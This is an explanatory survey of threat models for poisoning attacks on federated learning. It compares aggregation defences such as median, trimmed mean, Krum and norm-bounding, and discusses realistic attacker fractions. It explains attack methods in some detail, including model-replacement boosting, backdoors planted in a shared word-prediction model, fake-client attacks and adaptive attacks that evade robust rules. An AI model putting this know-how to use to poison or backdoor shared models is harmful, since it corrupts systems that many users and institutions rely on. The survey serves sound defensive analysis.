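# Threat models for poisoning attacks in collaborative training: the malicious fraction, the honest server and the size of updates

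## How poisoning works in collaborative training, and the assumptions behind it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with separate clients, which may be phones, companies or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and sends that back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

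The raw data never reaches the server, which is good for privacy but means the server cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A client can send a harmful change on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. The damage this can do depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do.

### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round, the server picks n of the N clients that have joined and sends each one the current model w, a list of d numbers. Client k trains its copy on its own sₖ examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers to lower the model's error on small batches of data. The client then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with to get its update uₖ, also a list of d numbers. Even for small models, d is large. One of the networks that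 McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters.

The server collects the updates, averages them with more weight for clients that have more data, and adds the result to the model:

w(new) = w + η · (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The factor η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round. With η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' trained models, which is how McMahan and colleagues wrote the method they named federated averaging. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey from a workshop at Google, gives 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical for training on phones.

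A client's influence on the average depends on its weight, which is its share of the data. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they propose changes of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 to one of the d numbers, the average is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.01, which is negative because the largest hospital's change outweighs the other two combined. If that hospital is malicious, the attacker controls a third of the clients but 60% of the weight in the average.

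### What one bad update does to an average

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data. For one of the d numbers, nine honest clients send 1.0 and the tenth sends −91. The sum is −82, so the mean is −8.2, and the model moves far in the opposite direction from the one the honest clients proposed. The median of the same ten values is 1.0.

An attacker can work out the −91 in advance. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make any weighted average come out as whatever it likes. If the client's weight is λ and the target is U, it takes U, subtracts the weighted sum of everyone else's updates, and divides by λ. Here that is (−8.2 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −91. The same arithmetic works in each of the d positions separately, so one client can dictate the whole aggregate for that round. (The word "Byzantine", which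 turns up in many titles in this field, comes from a classic problem in distributed computing. It describes a participant that may send anything at all, through malice or through a fault.)

The proof assumes the attacker knows every honest update, which a client does not normally see, but a rough guess can be enough. Once the model has nearly finished training, the honest updates are small, and an attacker can treat them as zero. To turn the shared model w into another model w*, the attacker sends w* − w multiplied by a boost factor that cancels the averaging. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives this factor as the round's total data divided by the product of η and the attacker's own data. With ten equal clients and η = 1, the factor is ten. This is the model-replacement attack from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit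 and colleagues, 2018), which used it to plant a hidden behaviour in a shared model with one client in one round.

Despite all this, people still use averaging. In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues found that working applications had implemented no other rule. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still calls federated averaging the most used aggregation algorithm, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as vulnerable to deceitful updates.

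### Rules that limit the damage

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with some combination of the updates that limits what a minority of bad ones can do.

The coordinate-wise median is the simplest. For each of the d positions, the server sorts the n values it received and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two when n is even. The result usually combines values from different clients.

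To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server again sorts the values in each position, but it drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) formally defines both rules. The server usually drops m values from each end, where m is the number of malicious clients in the round. It therefore needs a value for m before it starts, which can only come from the threat model.

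Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, works on whole updates. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts only the update with the lowest score. In the example above, with n = 10 and m = 1, each honest value has seven neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, while −91 scores 7 × 92² = 59,248. Krum counts only the nearest neighbours to guard against collusion. If the server summed the distances to all the updates, a group of malicious clients could send values extreme enough to move the mean far from the honest updates, and another malicious client could then submit that mean and be selected.

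Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates so that the server does not discard most of the honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues defined it as running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time. They also mentioned a shortcut, scoring every update once and averaging the best few, but left open whether it was safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) first proved that this version is robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They count a rule as robust if the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the spread of those updates, stays below some fixed number whatever the malicious clients send.

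In norm-bounding, the server shortens long updates before averaging them all. It sets a threshold τ and computes each update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. It multiplies any update longer than τ by τ divided by that length. This keeps the update's direction but reduces its length to τ, so boosting an update past τ has no further effect. With τ = 2, the −91 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.7.

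The table below compares the rules. The last column shows how much each rule harms the model when nobody is attacking. It comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients whose data differed.

| Rule | Result for nine values of 1.0 and one of −91 | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −8.2 | 86.6% |
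| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean (m = 1) | 1.0 | 86.6% |
| Krum (m = 1) | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum (m = 1, average of five) | 1.0 | 86.2% |
| Norm-bounding (τ = 2) | 0.7 | 86.6% |

Krum's 46.9% is the cost of learning from one client per round, and it goes some way to explain why practitioners prefer Multi-Krum.

The middle column makes the rules look better than they are, because real honest clients never agree exactly. When their values differ, a robust rule stops the crude attack but still lets the attacker shift the aggregate slightly without being noticed. Suppose the nine honest values run from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, so their average is 1.0. If the attacker sends −91, the median of all ten is 0.95. The gap of 0.05 between the aggregate and the honest average is the bias. The attacker gets the same bias by sending 0.6, and nobody could identify that update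 as suspicious because an honest client has sent the same value. The plain mean would then be 0.96, slightly closer to the honest average than the median is.

Subtle attacks are easier to hide when the clients' data differ more. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that the median and the trimmed mean often become less effective with such data, and give the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases. A cancer centre's honest update may differ more from the other updates than a careful attacker's does.

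### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ in how the attacker produces the bad update. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a client trains on and then lets training run as normal. A malicious hospital might relabel malignant scans as benign, or keep the labels and alter the images in ways a reviewer would miss. The resulting update is harmful, but it still comes from real training on some dataset, which limits what it can look like. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, as in the −91 example.

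Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced it, tested it on a word-prediction model with 80,000 participants. Eight compromised participants were enough to make the planted behaviour appear half of the time, whereas an attacker who could change only the data needed 400. A rule that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands data poisoning, because poisoned data reaches the server as a poisoned update. A defence that works only against data poisoning may need far fewer resources. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping how much data each client contributes is highly effective.

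Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. A backdoor attack leaves accuracy unchanged except on inputs that carry a chosen feature or trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. In a cancer-detection model, the feature could be a mark on the scan or the make of the scanner. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a continuum between the two, since an attacker may want to ruin the model for everyone except a small group. The survey also warns that defences built for untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors. Median-type rules protect the general direction of training, which a backdoor hardly disturbs.

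Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are easier to notice. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because they reduce performance on the main task. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study untargeted attacks partly because they can go undetected for a long time. Both can be right, since a collapse in accuracy is obvious but a loss of two percentage points is easy to blame on the data.

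Usage varies, so anyone comparing papers should check the definitions first. Some authors use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, but Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish them. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues classify altering model parameters as data poisoning in one passage and as model poisoning in the next.

### Phones and institutions

Cross-device training uses phones or similar devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* puts the population at a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. Each device will probably take part only once, and the server has no lasting identifier for it. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 institutions, such as banks or hospitals. The server can identify each one by name, and most take part in every round.

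The survey concludes that an attacker with one client may be insignificant in the first setting and have "enormous impact" in the second. The difference depends on how easily norm-bounding can limit the attack and how often the attacker can take part, as well as on the attacker's weight. A phone among 5,000 equal participants has a weight of 0.02%, but the result of Blanchard and colleagues implies that it could still dictate the average by boosting its update 5,000-fold. However, norm-bounding can easily cut down a boost of that size, and the phone is unlikely to take part again while honest clients go on training. One hospital among ten needs only a tenfold boost, and it can try again in every round, adjusting its attack each time.

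### Three assumptions in one paragraph

*Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) sets out its threat model in a short passage that contains most of the assumptions a reader needs to question in such a model. SplitFed is a variant of federated learning in which each client holds only the first layers of the network, up to a "cut layer", and a server holds the rest. A client's update covers only its own layers, so the update's dimension, d, is smaller than in standard federated learning.

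Khan and colleagues assume an attacker that sends malicious updates to corrupt the training. It controls M of the N clients, with M/N set to 0.2, a share they call "practical in current deployments". The attacker knows the honest clients' gradients but can change only its own. This knowledge gives it an advantage, and Khan and colleagues present the scenario as an upper bound on how well their attacks can work. They also assume that the server is honest, meaning that it provides legitimate service, and that "low dimensional model updates are possible". They name Google and Amazon as examples of companies that might run such a server. They suggest a practical setting in which several hospitals jointly train a cancer-detection model, and some of the hospitals are malicious and want to spoil the result.

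These assumptions are common in the field but not necessarily safe. Blanchard and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume a reliable server, and McMahan and colleagues mention briefly that clients must still trust the server to some extent. Khan and colleagues don't support the word "practical" with a count of compromised clients in any real system. The hospital example does not by itself mean that updates are small, since their size depends on the model and where the designers split it.

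An attack that assumes a malicious fraction of 20% can be credible in one setting and far-fetched in another. Two hospitals out of ten could conceivably collude, but it is hard to imagine an attacker controlling 200 million phones out of a billion.

The assumption that the server is honest matters because every rule described above runs on the server, and a dishonest server can skip the rule. If the clients do not trust the server with their individual updates and let it see only the sum, it cannot take a median.

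An attacker can do more damage when updates are larger. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), when little is known about how honest updates vary, the error that an attacker can force on the median or the trimmed mean grows in proportion to √(εd), where ε = m/n is the malicious fraction and d is the number of values in the update. An attack that ruins a model with a million values per update may therefore do little to one with a thousand.

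## Specifying who attacks, what they know and what they can change

Khan and colleagues assume an attacker that sees every honest client's gradients and rewrites its own. A real attacker might have only one of these powers. Shejwalkar and colleagues separate such assumptions by describing an attacker along three dimensions: objective, knowledge and capability.

### The three dimensions

Attackers' objectives differ in three ways. An attacker can violate integrity, by getting particular inputs past a model that otherwise works, or availability, by making the service worse for its ordinary users. The attacker can target a chosen set of inputs or all of them, and can seek one particular wrong answer or count any wrong answer as success. Shejwalkar and colleagues study untargeted attacks that violate availability by causing any wrong answer on all inputs. They suggest a commercial motive, in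 which a company could gain on a competitor by lowering the accuracy of the competitor's model by a few percentage points.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the model and about other clients' data. A "nobox" attacker knows neither the model's parameters nor its outputs, while a "whitebox" attacker knows both whenever the server picks a client the attacker controls. To see the model that a phone is training, an attacker has to break into the phone, because the phone suggests words using a different copy. An attacker might know every client's data or only the data on the clients it controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only the second case, because an attacker on a deployed system could not realistically read every client's data.

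Capability also has two parts, the attacker's access to clients and how often it poisons them. Model poisoning requires control of the client's device, while data poisoning requires only a way to change the client's data. An "offline" attacker poisons its clients once, before training starts, while an "online" attacker keeps poisoning them and adapts as the model changes.

### Eight combinations, of which two survive

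With the objective and the knowledge of data settled, three yes-or-no choices remain, which makes eight possible attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues keep two.

| The attacker changes | Sees the model in training | Attacks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No | Once | Contradictory |
| Updates | No | Repeatedly | Contradictory |
| Updates | Yes | Once | Wastes its access |
| Updates | Yes | Repeatedly | Kept |
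| Data | No | Once | Kept |
| Data | No | Repeatedly | Has nothing to adapt to |
| Data | Yes | Once | Wastes its access |
| Data | Yes | Repeatedly | Wastes its access |

It is contradictory to assume that an attacker can rewrite a client's updates but cannot see the model, because anyone who can rewrite the updates has already broken into the device, where the model can be read. An attacker who cannot see the model also has no use for repeated data poisoning, because the attacker cannot tell how the model has changed or what new data would damage it.

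The argument against the wasteful cases is that an attacker would not put so much effort into a weaker attack. In cross-device training, only the few clients picked for a round receive the latest model, so an attacker would have to control a great many phones to follow the model through most rounds. An attacker with that many phones would use the strongest attack available, which is to write the updates directly and keep doing so.

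That leaves one-off data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model, and repeated model poisoning by an attacker who can see all of it. It is best to name them in words because the paper's text and table swap their numbers, so "T4" could mean either.

The cost argument is convincing for phones but weaker for institutions. A company or hospital that takes part in training receives the model in every round without breaking into anything. An employee there might be able to inspect the model and alter records, yet be unable to change the training software. That person could poison data as often as they liked while seeing the full model, which is one of the combinations that Shejwalkar and colleagues discard. A threat model for a small group of institutions should either include that combination or explain why staff could not carry out such an attack.

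### Why data poisoning is weaker

In data poisoning, the client's data determine the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate how this limits the attacker with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. If x is larger, a small increase in x raises the result by the same amount, so the slope with respect to x is 1 and the slope with respect to y is 0. If y is larger, the slopes swap. An average of these slopes over many examples stays between 0 and 1, so no choice of inputs can produce 5 or −91. An attacker who writes the update directly can enter any value, including −91.

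A data poisoner has some control over the size of its update. When Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately mislabelled data from FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer, the update grew larger as they added more mislabelled examples. This explains why capping each client's data works so well as a defence. It also means that a data poisoner facing a robust rule has to limit how much bad data it uses, because too much produces an update that the rule will discard.

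Even this attacker benefits from knowing the model's architecture. In one version of the attack, the attacker trains a stand-in model and gives each example the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. This attack did less damage when the stand-in's architecture differed from the real model's. A threat model for data poisoning should therefore specify whether the architecture is public.

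Data poisoning requires much less access to each device, so an attacker can reach more clients with the same effort (the next section gives estimates). Which of the two remaining attackers does more harm depends on how many clients each can reach.

### Compromised clients and fake clients

All the attackers described so far took over existing clients. An attacker can also create fake clients, for instance by running many simulated phones on one computer. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that poisoning research has split between these two assumptions, often without comparing them.

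One cost estimate for connected devices such as traffic cameras assumes that control of a hijacked device sells for $1 and that one device in a hundred runs the application under attack. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must then buy control of 10,000 devices, for $10,000. An attacker who wants 100 fake clients can use any 100 devices, for $100. The hundredfold difference comes from how rare the application is, so it would be the same at any price per device.

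Compromising a real client costs more than creating a fake one, but it gives the attacker real examples. The attacker can use them to compute what an honest update looks like and stay close to it. An attacker with only fake clients sees just the shared model that the server sends out.

Mozaffari and colleagues also tested a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generator's output to the fake clients. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients and set the malicious fraction to 10% of all clients. The server picked 25 clients per round. The table shows how much each attacker lowered accuracy, in percentage points.

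| Malicious clients | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm-bounding (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 37.1 |

Data from a single compromised client raised the damage to Multi-Krum from 1.3 points to 35.2, even though that client had only one photograph of an airplane and no examples of three of the ten classes. When the attacker had five compromised clients but merely copied their images instead of using the generator, Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points, because the copies produced updates that were too similar to show how honest ones vary. A threat model that allows fake clients but no compromised ones therefore has to exclude even one real participant who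 joins the attacker. It also has to exclude any public dataset resembling the clients' data, which Mozaffari and colleagues note would serve the attacker just as well.

Researchers disagree about which systems fake clients could enter. Mozaffari and colleagues think they could enter applications built on insecure third-party software, or a model trained on the users of a social network full of fake accounts, but not Gboard or Siri. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise assume that a production system can keep them out, and add that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning. By contrast, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, call fake clients a practical threat and give the example of a laptop simulating phones in Google's next-word prediction. Neither side reports an attempt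 to enrol fake clients in a live system. Whether they could enter a given system depends on how it checks that a client is a real device with a real owner, and a threat model can describe that check.

### Pushes that add up

Multi-Krum lost only 1.3 points to fake clients when Mozaffari and colleagues tested it with an older attack, which sends hugely enlarged updates that Multi-Krum is good at discarding. It can still fail against other fake-client attacks, such as PoisonedFL, which Xie and colleagues designed. On CIFAR-10, the older attack left Multi-Krum's error rate at 34.8%, the same as with no attack, while PoisonedFL raised it to 90%, which is what random guessing gives with ten classes.

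PoisonedFL is based on an observation about how attacks play out over many rounds. An attack that works out its best move afresh each time may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. Suppose each push that gets past the server's rule moves a parameter by 0.01. A thousand pushes in the same direction move it by 10. If the direction is random each time, the pushes mostly cancel, and the parameter typically ends up only about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3 from where it started. (Honest clients also pull the parameter back, which this sum ignores.)

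Xie and colleagues measured how much the malicious updates cancelled out across rounds in two earlier attacks on a digit-recognition model protected by the trimmed mean. They calculated the share of positions in the malicious update whose sign had flipped since the previous round. For the attack using fake clients, this share was always above 35%. For the other attack, in which the attacker sees the honest updates, it was only about 10% during most of the first thousand rounds, and the model did badly in those rounds. Later the share rose above 40% and the model recovered.

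PoisonedFL picks a plus or minus sign at random for each of the d positions before training begins, and every fake client keeps to those signs throughout. The attacker doesn't need to know which direction would be most harmful, since a model moved far enough in almost any random direction stops working. But each push must be small enough that the rule accepts it. The attacker checks this using the shared models, which every client receives. If the model isn't drifting in the chosen direction, the rule is probably discarding the pushes because they are too large.

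The attacker therefore doesn't need to see honest updates, have real data or know the server's rule. Xie and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets against eight defences. It beat seven rival attacks in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and defence, even though five of the rivals could see every honest update. One defence, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, classified all the fake clients as honest.

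The attack was much less effective against a defence called FLAME on a dataset of shopping records, where the error rose from 12.3% to 28.1%. The fake clients were also present throughout training, which ran for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. A project that stops after a few hundred rounds gives their pushes less time to add up. The paper's "20% of fake clients" means 240 fakes added to 1,200 genuine clients, so the malicious fraction of all clients is one sixth.

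One attacker controls all the fake clients in PoisonedFL. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, question whether malicious clients have to coordinate. Most attacks assume that these clients pool what they know and send matching updates. Mouri and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large numbers of hijacked phones, because the traffic could expose them and clients join and leave unpredictably. They also expect fake clients to fail verification checks. In their scenario, malware spreads to many phones and each copy works alone. It computes an honest update from the phone's own data and shifts it in a direction fixed in advance, by an amount estimated from the shared models it has received. Mouri and colleagues report that this attack got past eight defences. A threat model that forbids communication between malicious clients may therefore rule out fewer attacks than it seems to,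 since the malware's author can choose the shared aim before the attack starts.

### An adaptive attack as an optimisation

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, give it a general form. Let F be the server's aggregation rule, ū the average of the honest updates, and u′ the update that all m malicious clients send. The attacker solves:

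choose u′ to maximise ‖F(u′, …, u′, uₘ₊₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖

The double bars stand for distance, so the attacker looks for the update that causes the largest bias. The formula includes the rule F, so an update that F discards causes little or no bias. For rules that pick whole updates, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explicitly require that Krum select the malicious update, or that Multi-Krum include all m copies of it among the updates it averages.

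In this example, the server uses the trimmed mean with m = 1, and one attacker adds a value to the nine honest values from the previous section, which run from 0.6 to 1.4 and average 1.0. If the attacker sends 0.8, the server drops 0.6 and 1.4, and the remaining eight values average 0.975. If the attacker sends 0.6, the result is 0.95. Sending −91 also gives 0.95, because the server drops it along with 1.4. The plain average puts no limit on the bias an attacker can cause, but the trimmed mean limits it to 0.05 here, and the attacker can reach that limit by sending 0.6, which is within the honest range.

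The full problem is hard to solve with a million positions instead of one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simplify it by fixing a direction and searching only for the most damaging distance along it. Even this partial solution shows why a defence needs to be tested against an attack designed for it. They examined a defence that tries the shared model with and without each update and discards the updates that seem to make it worse. An existing attack reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.9 points, while an attack designed to exploit the defence's weakness reduced it by 56.3 points.

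The formula measures distance, which is an imperfect proxy for harm. In one test on handwritten digits, pushing Krum's result away from the honest average raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, because the direction happened to help. The formula also covers only a single round. PoisonedFL instead maximises the total movement over the whole of training, so it can succeed with pushes that look modest in any one round.

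### Whether the attacker can see the honest updates

To compute ū exactly, the attacker must know what every honest client is sending in the current round. Papers on poisoning often assume the attacker knows this. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr admit that such an attacker has "limited practical significance", but they argue that studying it shows how severe poisoning could become and lets server operators test their rules against a strong attacker.

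Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that a real client could not see the honest updates in time. In the systems they consider, each round lasts a fixed period and the server ignores late updates. An attacker who wants all the honest updates has to wait for the slowest honest client before computing and uploading its own, so it would often miss the deadline. Chen and colleagues would let malicious clients use only their own information and past updates from one another. Similarly, the threat model in *FLAegis*, a 2025 defence paper, lets attackers see their own updates and possibly those of other malicious clients, but not those of honest ones.

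The objection is plausible for phones, but Chen and colleagues argue it without measuring it. They report results only for backdoor attacks, not for the untargeted attacks, which are the ones they criticise for using honest updates. Their realistic setting also changes the clients' data, devices and connections at the same time, so their results do not isolate how much an attacker loses by not seeing the honest updates. The deadline matters less among a few institutions, where the server usually waits for everyone. There, an attacker cannot see the honest updates because clients send them to the server, not to each other. Reading them at the server requires a different threat model, in which the server is no longer secure.

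Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the honest updates. When their attacker couldn't see them, it computed substitutes from the clean data on its own clients, which made up 20% of all clients. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to attacks tailored to the server's rule.

| Dataset and rule | Honest updates known | Honest updates unknown |
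|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 24.3 | 20.1 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 30.0 | 2.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker did almost as well without seeing the honest updates. The clients' data all came from the same distribution, so the attacker could estimate the honest updates well from its own clients. In FEMNIST, each client has one person's handwriting, so these estimates are poorer. Their quality matters most with Krum, which adopts a single update, because the attacker has to place its own precisely enough to be chosen. Even with similar data, however, the gap can be large. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the loss under Krum fell from 49.1 points to 32.2 when the attacker could not see the honest updates.

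Whether the assumption is acceptable therefore depends on whether a paper proposes an attack or a defence. For a new attack, access to every honest update can exaggerate the danger, as the FEMNIST result with Krum shows, so the paper should also report results without it. For a new defence, the assumption is a reasonable precaution, because a rule that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand the same attack with less information, though it may still fail against a different one. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, Xie and colleagues gave five attacks access to every honest update, and these raised the error rate to at most 45%, half the rate that PoisonedFL reached without access to any.

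## Choosing the malicious fraction

The attackers in the previous section controlled between 10% and 20% of all clients. Researchers disagree about whether a real attacker could control that many. The highest fraction that papers call practical is 2,000 times the lowest. They disagree partly because their percentages measure different things.

### Three fractions for one attack

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together and one of them is malicious. The attacker controls 5% of the clients. If that hospital treats 30% of the patients and the server weights updates by data, as in federated averaging, the attacker has 30% of the weight in the average. A threat model that gives only the 5% understates the attacker's influence on the average by a factor of six.

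The attacker's share of one round's clients, ε = m/n, can differ from both. Among hospitals, ε usually equals the share of all clients, because every hospital takes part in every round. Among phones, it changes from round to round. If 10 of 1,000 phones are malicious, the attacker controls 1% of all clients. When the server draws 25 phones and one is malicious, ε is 4% for that round. In most rounds the server draws no malicious phones, so ε is zero.

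The aggregation rule determines which malicious fraction matters. For a weighted average, it is the malicious clients' share of the total weight. The same is true of norm-bounding if the server weights the shortened updates by data. A hospital with 30% of the weight can then move the average by up to 0.3τ, while one of 20 equal hospitals can move it by only 0.05τ. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum, as defined earlier, count every client once, so for them the relevant number is ε. These rules would count the large hospital as just one of 20 clients, which limits its influence if it is malicious but wastes much of its data if it is honest. The malicious share of all clients also matters because it determines the resources an attack requires and how often a malicious client gets into a round.

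Weight is also the easiest of the three to fake. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the server can't see the clients' data or how much of it they have, so it relies on what they report. If one of 20 equal hospitals claims ten times its real number of scans, its weight rises from 5% to 10/29, or 34%. A cap on the reported amount helps only if it is low. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a malicious client could plausibly hold up to 100 times the average client's data. In a round of 25 clients weighted by data, a client with 100 times as much data as each of the others would have 100/124 of the weight, or 81%.

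When Shejwalkar and colleagues consider institutions, they apply the malicious percentage to the people who supply the data, such as a bank's customers, rather than to clients. In their example, 50 institutions have up to 50 users each, and 50 users are malicious, which is 2% of all users if every institution has the full 50. The malicious users could be spread one to an institution, making every institution's data slightly bad, or they could all belong to the same institution, whose data would then be entirely bad.

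### The range in dispute

Earlier papers on untargeted attacks usually assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, papers on leading attacks assumed up to 25% and papers on defences up to 50%. These figures came from worst-case analysis. Shejwalkar (2023) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* that its attacks used up to 25% because most robust rules were claimed to withstand that much. This tests the claim fairly, but it is not evidence that an attacker could control 25% of clients in a real system.

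For cross-device training, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it practical for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model poisoning. Their main example is Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million Android phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues support the low figures with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their operating systems, pay for access to an existing network of hijacked phones, or build a new network by compromising a popular app. Buying 25% of a billion phones would cost $6.25 billion, while buying 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware software and Android's own checks for tampering, and would need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code compatible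 with an app that changes often. Engineers with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly, by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an insider at the app's developer is more likely to reach a double-digit percentage, but such a person could probably control the server too, and the usual threat model assumes an honest server.

The argument is convincing for Gboard, but the exact ceilings are a matter of judgement. Shejwalkar and colleagues took them from surveys and discussions among specialists, and describe them as orders of magnitude. They do not report a count of malicious phones in any system.

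Cost also limits how many phones an attacker can control, but the same number of phones is a very different percentage of the clients in different systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues define cross-device training as having anywhere from a few thousand to billions of clients. For an app with 10,000 users, 0.01% is one phone. An attacker who spent $2,500 on 100 phones and enrolled them all would control about 1% of the clients, a hundred times the supposed ceiling of 0.01%. A developer with a small app therefore cannot assume that Gboard's percentage applies. It would be better to estimate how many devices an attacker could afford and divide by the total number of clients.

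An attacker may already own the devices it uses. *Neurotoxin*, a paper on backdoor attacks, describes a hypothetical company that installs altered firmware on its employees' work phones so that the keyboard suggests an accusation of theft after a competitor's name. The company avoids most of the work of breaking into devices, but it would still need 100,000 of them to reach 0.01% of a billion clients, and ten million to reach 1%. The plausible upper limit on the malicious fraction therefore stays roughly the same for a keyboard used worldwide. In an app with 200,000 users, however, 100,000 devices would be half of all clients.

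The 20% that Khan and colleagues call practical is far above these ceilings. Two of their paper's four authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had also co-written the paper that put the limit for model poisoning at 0.01%. The two papers describe different settings, which resolves only part of the conflict. Khan and colleagues give hospitals as their example and test 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues set no percentage for model poisoning among institutions because they consider the attack impractical there. Institutions sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. Several would have to break their contracts together, or one would have to hack the others and risk prosecution.

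Neither paper offers evidence about hospitals. The cost argument for phones does not apply to them, because a hospital that chooses to cheat already controls its own computers. Contracts make cheating less likely but do not limit the percentage of malicious clients if it happens. One dishonest member of a group of five is 20% of the clients, while 20 dishonest members out of 100, as in Khan and colleagues' test, would require a conspiracy. The percentage also matters to their results, since they report that accuracy began to fall significantly only when 10% of the clients were malicious.

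Other authors call values in between "practical" or "realistic". *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) proposes an attack in which malicious clients train on genuine data but choose examples that make the model forget what it has learned. The paper calls anything below 20% realistic, then assumes at most 10% in its own threat model. Chen and colleagues agree that hijacking phones is expensive but still settle on 1% to 10%. They simulate 100 clients, so 1% is the smallest nonzero fraction they could have tested.

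The table converts these assumptions into phones for a system the size of Gboard.

| Who assumes it | Malicious share of all clients | Out of one billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier defences | Up to 50% | 500 million |
| Earlier attacks | Up to 25% | 250 million |
| Khan and colleagues | 20% | 200 million |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 10% | 100 million |
| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 million |
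| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | Up to 0.1% | 1 million |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | Up to 0.01% | 100,000 |

### How often a malicious client takes part

A malicious phone can do nothing until the server picks it. Suppose M of the N clients are malicious and the server draws n of them at random. The first client it draws is honest with probability (N − M)/N, the next with probability (N − M − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying n such factors gives the chance that the whole round is honest. When N is much larger than n, the chance that at least one malicious client takes part is close to

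1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ

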